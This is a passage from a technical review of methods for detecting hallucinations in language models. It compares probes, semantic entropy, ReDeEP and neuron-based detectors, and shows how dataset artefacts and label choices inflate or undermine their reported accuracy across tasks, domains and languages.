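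For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy was still poor, but the probes had little opportunity to learn how negation works, since there were only 550 of those sentences among about 16,000 others. *Truth is Universal*, a later paper that responds to this failure, reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

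Every label in this experiment recorded whether a sentence was true of the world, so a change of definition cannot explain the collapse.

Levinstein and Herrmann also doubt that better training data can fully solve the problem. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is clear to them, and among these, the true statements differ from the false ones in many other ways, such as being commonly believed or appearing in textbooks. A probe that had learned to detect common beliefs would do well on all six topics, but it would also label as true the myth that people use only 10% of their brains.

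Removing the labels does not remove this problem. Burns and colleagues had proposed Contrast-Consistent Search, which trains a probe on pairs of opposite statements without saying which is true. If p₊ is the probe's score for a statement and p₋ its score for the negation, training minimises

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term requires the two scores to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. A probe can satisfy both perfectly by giving 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method, the probe for the last layer almost did this, with average scores of 0.97 and 0.04. The probes' accuracy across layers and training runs was between 50% and 57%.

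### Semantic entropy

A different approach is to measure how much a model's answers vary. In June 2024, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, described a method that needs no labelled hallucinations. It samples about ten answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did in their calibration tests. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model decides. The semantic entropy is then

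H = −Σ p(C) · ln p(C)

where p(C) is the share of answers in group C. If all ten answers say that the capital of France is Paris, H is 0. If seven say one thing and three another, it is 0.61. If a model gives ten different dates for Lena's birthday, it is 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. A probe trained on the model's final internal state averaged 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Ordinary entropy, which treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, averaged 0.691.

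The grouping can go wrong. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method treated these as two different meanings and raised a false alarm.

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only "confabulations", which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. If a model has learned a myth and repeats it ten times, its answers have a semantic entropy of 0. They think grouping such errors with confabulations is unhelpful because the mechanisms differ.

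### Probes that predict semantic entropy

With sampling, each answer takes five to ten times as much computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduced the number of samples needed by 41% on average, but a trained probe needs no sampling. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) calculated the semantic entropy of the answers to a set of training questions and divided the questions into high and low groups. Without having to check whether the answers were right, they then fitted a logistic regression that predicts a question's group from the internal state behind a single answer.

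The probes worked almost as well when they read the model's state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. In another test, Kossen and colleagues added to each question a passage containing its answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it hadn't been trained on such passages.

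Semantic entropy probes and ordinary probes trained on correctness had similar AUROCs for detecting wrong answers within a dataset. On new datasets, the semantic entropy probes' AUROCs were 0.02 to 0.10 higher, depending on the model, but still lower than those from sampling.

One possible reason is that uncertainty is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world. Semantic entropy also has the same exact definition for every dataset, so this result is what one would expect if unclear definitions harmed detectors. But it fits equally well with Kossen and colleagues' explanation that a correctness probe may learn which subjects the model tends to get right in one dataset, which doesn't help in the next. The exact definition of semantic entropy also covers only part of what people mean by hallucination.

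Semantic entropy probes can also learn shortcuts. Their scores were suspiciously high on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, even at early layers. Many BioASQ questions have yes-or-no answers, which allow only two meanings and so cap entropy at 0.69. A probe can predict low entropy by recognising a yes-or-no question, without any information about the model's knowledge.

### Word overlap and answer length

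Labels can also introduce shortcuts. Researchers often decide automatically whether an answer is right by comparing its words with those of a reference answer. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Its score combines the share of the answer and the share of the reference that this sequence covers. Many studies label an answer as hallucinated if the score is below 0.3.

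If the reference is the single word "Paris", a correct answer of n words scores 2/(n + 1). "It's Paris" scores 0.67 and passes. "The capital of France is Paris" has six words and scores 0.29, so it is labeled a hallucination. Any detector that responds to answer length will appear to do well when judged against these labels.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured the effect with two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three sets of questions. People first checked 200 of Mistral's answers. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE labelled as hallucinated were wrong, compared with 74% for labels from GPT-4o mini, a language model used as a judge. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these figures exaggerate how often either method fails in general.

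The researchers then scored several detectors against both sets of labels. For Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | What it measures | Word-overlap labels | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How improbable the answer is to the model | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| EigenScore | How much the internal states of several answers differ | 0.873 | 0.669 |
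| eRank | How many dimensions the internal states occupy | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Semantic entropy | How much the meaning of several answers varies | 0.836 | 0.729 |

The paper reports a 45.9% fall for perplexity, but that percentage is relative to the lower score. Relative to the original score, the fall is 31%. The inflation also depends on the model and the dataset. For Llama, semantic entropy's average AUROC was slightly higher with the judge (0.760) than with word-overlap labels (0.751).

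EigenScore, which reads internal states, correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so the researchers tested length alone as a detector. Against the judge's labels, the average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.747 and 0.694 for EigenScore and 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. Repeating the sentences of Mistral's NQ-Open answers four times, which adds no information, raised an AUROC based on word overlap from 0.852 to 0.964.

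Wrong answers tended to be longer even by the judge's labels, so length is not purely an artefact. A detector could legitimately use length on similar questions, but length does little to help a user who wants to know whether a particular date is right.

These experiments did not include trained probes like SAPLMA. However, training a probe on word-overlap labels would reward it for learning answer length, and Kossen and colleagues used a word-overlap measure to grade short answers. They used GPT-4 to grade longer answers, and semantic entropy probes still transferred better on those, by 6 points for Llama 3 70B.

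### ReDeEP: the document against the model's memory

SAPLMA checks whether statements are true. Many commercial systems give the model documents to work from (retrieval-augmented generation), and there the question is whether the answer is faithful to those documents. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) count an answer as hallucinated if the retrieved text contradicts it or doesn't support it. They suspected that this happens when a model relies on knowledge stored in its weights instead of the retrieved text, and they designed a score for its use of each.

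The external context score measures how much the model uses the document. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which assigns weights to earlier tokens. For each head, the method selects the 10% of document tokens with the largest weights and averages their final-layer vectors. It then calculates the cosine similarity between this average and the vector of the token the model is writing. A high value means the new token is close in meaning to the part of the document the head weighted most heavily.

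The parametric knowledge score measures how much the model uses knowledge stored in its feed-forward layers. It converts the model's state just before and just after such a layer into next-token probabilities, then measures how far apart the two sets are. A large difference suggests that the layer has added stored knowledge.

The hallucination score for a token is a weighted difference:

score = α · Σ (parametric scores) − β · Σ (external context scores)

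The sums cover the layers and heads whose scores were most closely related to hallucination in a tuning dataset. An answer's score is the average over its tokens. If a model summarizing an article about the Eiffel Tower's height adds the tower's opening date from memory, the parametric score should be high and the context score low, so the method should flag the date even though it is correct.

Sun and colleagues reported the best AUROCs to date on two datasets, RAGTruth and Dolly. For Llama 2 7B, ReDeEP scored 0.733 on RAGTruth, or 0.746 when it worked on chunks of text instead of tokens. SAPLMA scored 0.704 on RAGTruth but only 0.537 on Dolly. *SEReDeEP* (2025) later added semantic entropy to the two scores that ReDeEP uses.

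### A rule that recognises only the task

In September 2025, Dubanowska and colleagues examined where ReDeEP's score on RAGTruth came from. The dataset contains 17,790 answers from six language models, with hallucinations marked by hand. The models answered everyday questions from supplied passages, summarised news articles, or did data-to-text writing, which meant describing a business from structured data in JSON format.

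Human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama 2 7B's data-to-text answers, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore wrote a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and no others, regardless of content. Its AUROC was 0.712, higher than SAPLMA's 0.704 and close to ReDeEP's 0.733.

Some detectors flagged every test answer, so the share they got right is the hallucination rate for each task: 82% for data-to-text, 35% for question answering and 34% for summaries. With equal numbers from each task, data-to-text makes up 54% of the hallucinated answers but only 12% of the sound ones. For a random pair of one hallucinated and one sound answer, a rule that simply scores data-to-text answers above all others ranks the pair correctly 47.9% of the time and ties 46.6% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.712.

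Pooling tasks can raise a detector's AUROC as well as lower it. ReDeEP scored 0.732 overall, but when Dubanowska and colleagues separated the tasks, it scored only 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on data-to-text. On data-to-text, it usually gave sound answers higher hallucination scores than hallucinated ones.

This does not prove that ReDeEP responds to the type of task, but the low scores within each task make other explanations of the overall figure unlikely. Internal states certainly contain information about the type of task. When the researchers trained a logistic regression to recognise the JSON task from the last layer's activations, it made no ranking errors. The rule also came close to ReDeEP on Llama 2 13B, scoring 0.809 against ReDeEP's 0.818.

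They do not blame RAGTruth, whose creators reported results for each task separately. The trouble began when later papers published only the combined score.

### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

Dubanowska and colleagues then took detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about passages from Wikipedia. Besides ReDeEP, SAPLMA and logistic regression, they tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a classifier using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a list of more interpretable features. The AUROCs for Llama 2 7B were:

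| Detector | RAGTruth, all tasks | RAGTruth, questions only | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.690 | 0.514 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.570 | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.636 | 0.516 |
| Sparse autoencoder classifier | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.485 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.682 | 0.503 |

On RAGTruth, simple logistic regression beat the more elaborate methods. On SQuAD, every detector performed close to chance. SAPLMA caught all the hallucinated answers there, but only because it flagged nearly every answer, and 74% of the answers it flagged were not hallucinated.

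The drop from 0.795 overstates how badly the probe transfers, because the mixture of tasks inflates the first number. A fairer comparison is with a logistic regression trained on SQuAD itself, which scored 0.686. Internal states therefore did carry some usable information about SQuAD answers, but the probe trained on RAGTruth did not detect it. ReDeEP's result is harder to interpret because the paper also lists 0.516 as the method's ordinary SQuAD score, so it may work badly on that dataset however it is tuned.

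Some of the AUROCs may also be too low. The sparse autoencoder classifier has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 wherever it flagged every answer, and logistic regression's AUROC nearly always equals its recall. Both patterns would be expected if the researchers had calculated AUROC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of the underlying scores. A cut-off that no longer suited the new data would then push the AUROC towards 0.5 even if the scores still ranked the answers partly correctly, as they did for SAPLMA on OPT's own statements. SAPLMA's figures in the Samsung study do not show this pattern, but its AUROC also fell, to 0.552.

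ReDeEP had a similar problem with its settings, which researchers have to choose for each dataset. With Llama 3 8B, it scored 0.622 on Dolly using settings chosen for Dolly, and 0.501 using settings chosen for RAGTruth.

### Did the missing definition cause the failure?

Besides calling for a rigorous mathematical definition of hallucination, Dubanowska and colleagues give researchers these guidelines:

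- Compare a detector with naive rules based on features of the training set, and with simple linear probes.
- Train or tune it on one dataset and test it on another.
- Check that it obeys logic, for example by reversing its verdict when a sentence is negated.
- Try to make it highlight the part of an answer that is wrong.

They also recommend narrower targets, such as whether the model knows the person or thing in the question.

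The experiment does not show how much a definition would help, because the inputs and the labels changed together. In RAGTruth, people marked unsupported parts of the models' answers. For SQuAD, Llama 3 70B compared each answer with a reference answer. Suppose a passage names beer pong as a popular drinking game, and a model answers "beer pong" but adds a detail about the game's origins that isn't in the passage. An annotator using RAGTruth's approach could mark the detail as a hallucination, while a judge looking for "beer pong" would probably accept the answer. Nobody labelled the same answers both ways, so it is unknown how often the two methods would disagree.

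RAGTruth allows a partial check of how detectors transfer between tasks, because the same annotation project covered all three of its tasks. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on one task and tested them on another, the AUROC for Llama 2 7B was between 0.45 and 0.56. This suggests that changing the inputs is enough to make the probes fail. The evidence is limited, though, because the same probes scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on the tasks they were trained on, so their scores had little room to fall. Some transfers also did better than chance. For Llama 3 8B, a random forest trained on data-to-text scored 0.634 on question answering.

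The data-to-text shortcut can inflate a detector's score under a precise definition of hallucination too. If one task produces far more hallucinations than the others under that definition, the detector can score higher by recognising that task.

Dubanowska and colleagues say their results do not definitively show that general detectors are impossible. They say a new method might succeed, and existing ones might do much better than chance on particular pairs of datasets or with a narrower definition of hallucination, such as one limited to untruthful answers.

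## Tests of detectors on new datasets, domains and languages

Dubanowska and colleagues changed the inputs and the labels at the same time when they moved from RAGTruth to SQuAD. Other researchers have made smaller changes, some only to the wording of the prompt and others to the set of questions, the language or the whole task. Claims that detectors do or don't generalise often refer to different changes.

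### New prompts for familiar questions

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, studied the mistakes that models make on questions they can answer. They put each question to a model six times in a plain format, kept the questions it got right every time, and asked those again with different prompts. Some prompts told the model to be accurate, some imitated a nervous user or an ordinary request, and some cast the model as Bob, a student who only needs to pass a hard test. The models now got 4–14% of the questions wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful.

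For each type of prompt, Simhi and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate these mistakes from correct answers, then tested it on the other types. With Llama on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the probes scored within 5% of probes trained and tested on the same type of prompt. Results were similar for Gemma and Mistral models. Different types of prompt often caused mistakes on different questions. For any two types, only 29–47% of the questions answered wrongly with at least one were answered wrongly with both.

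This is good evidence that a probe can still work when the wording changes. But the model, the source of the questions and the labelling rule (an exact match with the answer key) stayed the same. The test also left out every question the model could not answer, and those cause many of the errors that users see.

### New sets of questions

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, trained detectors on one of four English question-answering datasets and tested them on the other three. Their own detector uses one score per layer, a few dozen numbers in total, instead of reading thousands of activations directly. At each layer, a transformer updates a token's vector by adding the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. The score measures how closely the direction of this update matches the tokens that attention weighted most heavily. A close match suggests that the update mainly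 carries information from the text, and a poor match suggests that the feed-forward layers added stored knowledge.

This detector's AUROC was at least 0.66 on every dataset it had not trained on. On average, its AUROC was 8.6% lower than on the training dataset, compared with drops of 10.2% for SAPLMA and 11.7% for semantic entropy probes. All three therefore transferred fairly well between datasets that mostly require short factual answers.

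Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, tried a longer move, from three general datasets to the biomedical questions of BioASQ. They suspected that a model's internal state at the end of an answer still contains much information about the question, including its topic, and that probes learn to rely on it. Their method removes some of this information. If q is the internal state at the end of the question and a is the state at the end of the answer, the probe reads

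a⊥ = a − (a·q / q·q) q

For example, if q is (2, 0) and a is (3, 1), the formula subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (0, 1), which is perpendicular to q. A small neural network then reads the most informative parts of a⊥ from several layers. The AUROCs on BioASQ were:

| Model | SAPLMA, trained on BioASQ | SAPLMA, trained on general questions | Subtraction method, trained on BioASQ | Subtraction method, trained on general questions |
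|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.757 | 0.592 | 0.746 | 0.722 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.792 | 0.568 | 0.775 | 0.756 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.817 | 0.553 | 0.784 | 0.767 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.832 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.775 |

SAPLMA lost 0.17 to 0.26, far more than in Zhang and colleagues' test, whereas the subtraction method lost at most 0.025. The paper reports a gain of up to 21 percentage points over the best older probe, but that figure comes from a comparison with SAPLMA. Compared with the older probe that transferred best for each model, the gain is still large, at 11 to 19 points.

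Yao and colleagues also trained a probe for each of the two Qwen models that read only the question. These probes scored 0.711 and 0.730 on BioASQ, achieving about four-fifths of the full method's margin over guessing, which makes the full method's result less impressive. A question-only probe can learn which questions a model tends to get wrong, but it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. BioASQ's many yes-or-no questions may also have raised the probes' scores, as Kossen and colleagues suspected had happened with their own results.

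### A new language

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, separated a change of language from a change of dataset. They translated TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, into Arabic and kept the 772 questions whose meaning survived. They also used HalluScore, a different set of questions written for Arabic. Six models answered the questions, and GPT-4o labelled all the answers. The detector, a small neural network, read how the internal states and attention patterns changed from layer to layer, along with the probabilities of the tokens. Averaged over the six models, the AUROCs were:

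| What changed | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | AUROC of a detector trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English TruthfulQA | Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Language | Arabic TruthfulQA | English TruthfulQA | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Dataset | Arabic TruthfulQA | HalluScore | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Dataset | HalluScore | Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Both | English TruthfulQA | HalluScore | 0.65 | 0.68 |
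| Both | HalluScore | English TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.72 |

Changing the language hurt detectors' performance more than changing the dataset did. When tested on HalluScore, detectors trained on Arabic TruthfulQA did slightly better than those trained on HalluScore itself. Alansari and colleagues suggest that HalluScore's harder and more ambiguous questions make it noisier training data.

The results behind these averages varied widely between models. For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained in English had an AUROC of 0.78 on Arabic answers, the same as one trained in Arabic. For SILMA, a model optimised for Arabic, the AUROC was 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Alansari and colleagues found that the English and Arabic features of Phi-4-mini overlapped more, which may explain why its English-trained detector also worked on Arabic.

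The HalluScore figures are less certain than the others because the models got most of the questions wrong. Phi-4-mini's scores imply that only about nine of its 206 test answers were sound, and with so few, the AUROC can easily move by several points. The researchers also helped the detectors with the new language by rescaling the test features using the test answers themselves. A developer who did the same would need a batch of answers in the new language, but no labels.

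### A new kind of task

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, made the largest changes. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons (single units in its feed-forward layers) were enough to predict whether it would answer general-knowledge questions wrongly. The method multiplies each neuron's activation by the size of its outgoing weights, then fits a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most of the regression weights to zero. The neurons with nonzero regression weights are the "hallucination neurons".

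Vaddi and Vaddi trained a detector of this kind in each of six domains and tested it in all six. The tasks were to answer general-knowledge questions, identify the holding of a court case, classify the sentiment of financial news, answer school science questions, judge whether an action is wrong, and say whether a piece of code has a security flaw. The average AUROCs for five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters were:

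| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
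| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The detectors averaged 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. They barely worked on code, even after training on it, and excluding code raises the averages to 0.82 and 0.59. All five models showed a clear gap between within-domain and cross-domain scores, from 0.16 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.29 for Phi-3.5-mini.

In every dataset, an answer that did not match the answer key was labelled a hallucination. This rule is very broad, since few people would call a misjudged news sentence a hallucination. The task format also changed with the domain. Vaddi and Vaddi attribute the relatively good transfer between law and science to shared logical reasoning, but those are also the two multiple-choice datasets, so the shared format could explain it equally well.

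Some detectors did much worse than guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. With Nemotron-Mini-4B, the detector trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions. Reversing its predictions would raise this to 0.79, above the 0.563 it achieved on code. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that neurons that predict errors in one domain can predict correct answers in another.

A simpler possibility is that the detector had learned to recognise which answer the model gave. If a model says "yes" too readily when asked about security flaws and "no" too readily when asked whether an action is wrong, a detector that responds to "yes" would pick out errors in the first task and correct answers in the second, without having learned anything about hallucination.

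Vaddi and Vaddi also argue that different domains involve different populations of hallucination neurons. Their detectors select different neurons in different domains, but this is weak evidence of different mechanisms because the selection is unstable even within one domain. When they retrained a detector on the same domain with a new random seed, on average only 47% of the neurons chosen in either run were chosen in both. Switching the neurons off changed the hallucination rate by only about 0.2 percentage points, so they may be signs of errors that arise elsewhere in the network.

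### Directions inside the model

A linear detector measures how far a model's internal state lies along some direction. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared these directions across datasets in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They gave three models ready-made texts from three datasets, some sound and some hallucinated, then subtracted the average internal state for the sound texts from the average for the hallucinated ones. The result is a vector that points from the sound texts toward the hallucinated ones.

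Using this one direction alone, detection reached an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.952 for logistic regression on the full internal state. Removing the direction from the data reduced the AUROC to 0.499. Such a detector should therefore transfer to a new dataset only if that dataset has a similar direction.

The researchers measured similarity by the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Between datasets it averaged 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees, so the directions were nearly perpendicular. When they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different categories of question, the cosine between the halves was 0.85, or about 32 degrees, so a change of topic within the dataset preserved most of the direction.

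Labelled examples from the new dataset restored only part of the detectors' lost performance. After Lee and colleagues adapted Mistral's detectors with 500 of these examples, the average AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.93 for detectors trained within the dataset. That gap of 0.23 is large, although they describe the result as rapid recovery.

They attribute the perpendicular directions to different types of hallucination. For example, TruthfulQA contains popular misconceptions, whereas FaithDial, another of the three datasets, contains chatbot replies that are unfaithful to a supplied text. They argue that the result of splitting TruthfulQA in half supports this explanation over quirks of the datasets, because similar hallucinations produced similar directions. But the two halves share their authors, format and labelling rule, so we would expect a high cosine if any of these determined the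 direction. A better test would compare two datasets with the same type of hallucination but different makers.

Lee and colleagues have other reasons to think the direction is more than a quirk. Text length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.61. Pushing Qwen2.5 7B's internal states along the direction made the model less truthful on TruthfulQA, and removing the direction made it more truthful.

However, the direction did not detect hallucinations in answers that the model wrote itself. In a small pilot, the instruction-tuned version of the same model answered TruthfulQA questions, producing 447 factual and 370 hallucinated answers. On these, the direction learned from ready-made answers had an AUROC of 0.477, slightly below chance, and it was almost perpendicular to the direction computed from the model's own answers. The dataset was the same, so switching from reading answers to writing them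 was enough to make the detector fail. This matters in practice because users need warnings about what a model writes.

### Recalling knowledge without being right

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model's internal states mainly record whether it is recalling stored knowledge. Recall often leads to a right answer, so a detector that measures recall can appear to measure truth, even though recall can also lead to a wrong answer.

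They start from a three-step account by Geva and colleagues of how models recall facts, similar to the process that Zucchet and colleagues found in their biography model. Suppose a model has to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Its early layers collect what it has stored about Obama, attention in the middle layers copies some of this to the last token, and the upper layers extract the attribute needed to complete the sentence, ideally "Honolulu".

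A model trained on many texts that mention Obama and Chicago together may produce "Chicago" instead. It still goes through all three steps, but the strong association between Obama and Chicago outweighs the correct fact. Cheang and colleagues call this an associated hallucination. If the prompt names someone the model has no information about, such as Brenda Johnston, the model has little to collect or copy. It then produces a plausible city that has no connection with her, which is an unassociated hallucination.

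The researchers separated associated from unassociated hallucinations by blocking attention to the person's name and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. A large change means the answer depended on what the model had stored about that person. They classed a wrong answer as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B completed 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. It gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

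Correct answers and associated hallucinations looked alike inside the model. Their name vectors had similar lengths, while those for unassociated hallucinations were about 5% shorter in the middle layers. In early layers, the last token's vector was nearly the same for every prompt, with a cosine of about 0.9 between prompts. By layer 25, information about each person had made these vectors less similar, and the cosine had fallen to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated hallucinations. It was still about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations, because little information distinguishing one unknown person from another had reached the last token.

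Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to separate each kind of error from correct answers. The AUROCs for Llama were:

| What the detector reads | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Internal state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
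| Popularity of the person's Wikipedia page | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers defined the groups. They put answers that depended little on the name in the unassociated group, so a detector that measures dependence on the name is bound to find them easily. The results for associated hallucinations, which depend on stored knowledge as much as correct answers do, are more informative. The best detector reaches only 0.69 on these. This is better than guessing, so the internal states may contain some information about truth beyond recall, but not enough for a reliable warning.

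Associated hallucinations made up only 16% of the errors overall, but their share was higher for famous people, rising from about 1% for people with the least-read Wikipedia pages to about 29% for those with the most-read pages. Users who mostly ask about well-known subjects will therefore see more of the errors that detectors miss.

The mixture of errors can also change a detector's score on a new dataset, even if the definition of hallucination stays the same. An AUROC for mixed errors is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by each kind's share of the errors. A detector with an AUROC of 0.69 for errors from misleading associations and 0.93 for the other kind would score about 0.93 on the least-known people, 0.86 on the best-known, and 0.69 on a dataset with only misleading-association errors.

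This evidence comes from two base models completing short sentences about people. Cheang and colleagues did not test their detectors on other datasets, and their account of recall may not apply to summaries or long answers.

### Comparing the explanations

Detectors can fail to transfer even without conflicting definitions of hallucination. Vaddi and Vaddi compared every answer with an answer key, and Alansari and colleagues used one judge for both languages, but detectors still lost much of their accuracy. In Alansari and colleagues' tests, they lost little between the two Arabic datasets, as one would expect if consistent labels help. But we can't tell how much the shared judge contributed, because the experiment was not repeated with labels that followed different rules.

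The explanation that detectors learn artefacts of the dataset or task has the most direct support, because in several experiments a feature unrelated to truth made a large difference to performance. Lee and colleagues' detector failed when the model wrote the answers itself. Yao and colleagues improved transfer by removing information about the question. In the Samsung study, a rule that recognised only the type of task scored nearly as well as a leading detector. But probes must learn more than artefacts of the prompt, because Simhi and colleagues' probes still worked on new prompts.

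There is also good evidence that hallucinations differ in their internal causes. Some comes from the contrast between associated and unassociated errors. More comes from Simhi and colleagues, who tested steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal states to push them towards those typical of correct answers. Steering corrected 13–21% of mistakes on questions the model could answer, but only 5–7% on questions it could not. It is less clear that these differences cause transfer to fail. To show that, researchers would have to sort the errors in both datasets by kind, then check whether detectors transfer well only when the kinds match. None of these studies did so.

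Recall explains why some errors are hard to detect even for a detector trained on similar ones, but not why SAPLMA scored 0.817 on Qwen3 14B's biomedical answers after training on such answers and only 0.553 after training on general questions. The internal states contained a usable signal that the transferred detector missed. If the three steps of recall are the same for every subject, a detector that measured only recall should transfer fairly well, at least to datasets full of unfamiliar names, so probes that fail to transfer have probably learned something else as well.

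The most direct way to test how the definition of hallucination affects detection would be to label one set of outputs under two definitions, train a detector on each set of labels, and test both detectors against both sets. No study appears to have done this. *The Illusion of Progress* used two sets of labels for the same answers, but both were meant to record whether an answer was correct, so it compared a poor measure of correctness with a better one rather than comparing two definitions.

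Cheang and colleagues regrouped the errors of a single model. Detectors trained on unassociated hallucinations alone detected them with an AUROC of about 0.9. This fell to about 0.8 when associated hallucinations were added to the training data under the same label. Every answer was still correctly labelled as true or false, so a definition can make a detector worse just by grouping errors that have different causes.

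## Detection and mitigation within a narrow domain

Cheang and colleagues' detectors did worse when one label covered errors with different causes, which is a reason to give each detector a narrower task. A narrow task can also give annotators a shared standard to check against. If a detector only has to determine whether a cited court case exists, every annotator can check the same case database, and nobody has to decide whether a copied myth counts as a hallucination. Developers can narrow the task to one kind of error, one supplied source or one profession.

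### Whether the model knows a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an internal signal in Google's Gemma 2 models of whether the model has stored any facts about the person or thing in a question. They tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. These labels do not depend on any definition of hallucination.

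The researchers then ran the models' activations through sparse autoencoders, which leave most features at zero for any given token. For each feature, they calculated

separation = share of unknown entities that activate it − share of known entities that activate it

The researchers wanted a feature that worked for all four types of entity, so they chose the one that best separated known from unknown entities on its worst type. This "unknown" feature responds to the made-up player Wilson Brown and to altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". A corresponding "known" feature responds to LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*.

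These features affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown feature in the smaller Gemma chat model, it refused to answer nearly all questions about unknown entities, and even a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously refused to discuss. They had found both features in the base model, so post-training seems to have linked refusal to a signal that already existed. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

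The unknown feature works partly by reducing attention to the name, which stops the model from retrieving facts about it. It would not catch an associated hallucination, such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago, because the model recognises his name. Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain information. In an older Gemma chat model, this second feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73.

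### Invented names, dates and citations

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They chose such entities because they have clear boundaries, whereas a whole claim can't be checked until the sentence ends.

The labeled data consists of long answers that models wrote about scientific topics, famous people, court cases and research literature. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence, and marked each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The last two groups counted as hallucinated. The labels therefore depend on what a web search can confirm, so a real but obscure article may get the same label as an invented one.

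A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 84%. The researchers also inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If 30% of the entities in a dataset were invented, these rates would make almost a third of the "hallucinated" labels wrong. A narrow definition makes labels more consistent, but annotators can still apply it inaccurately.

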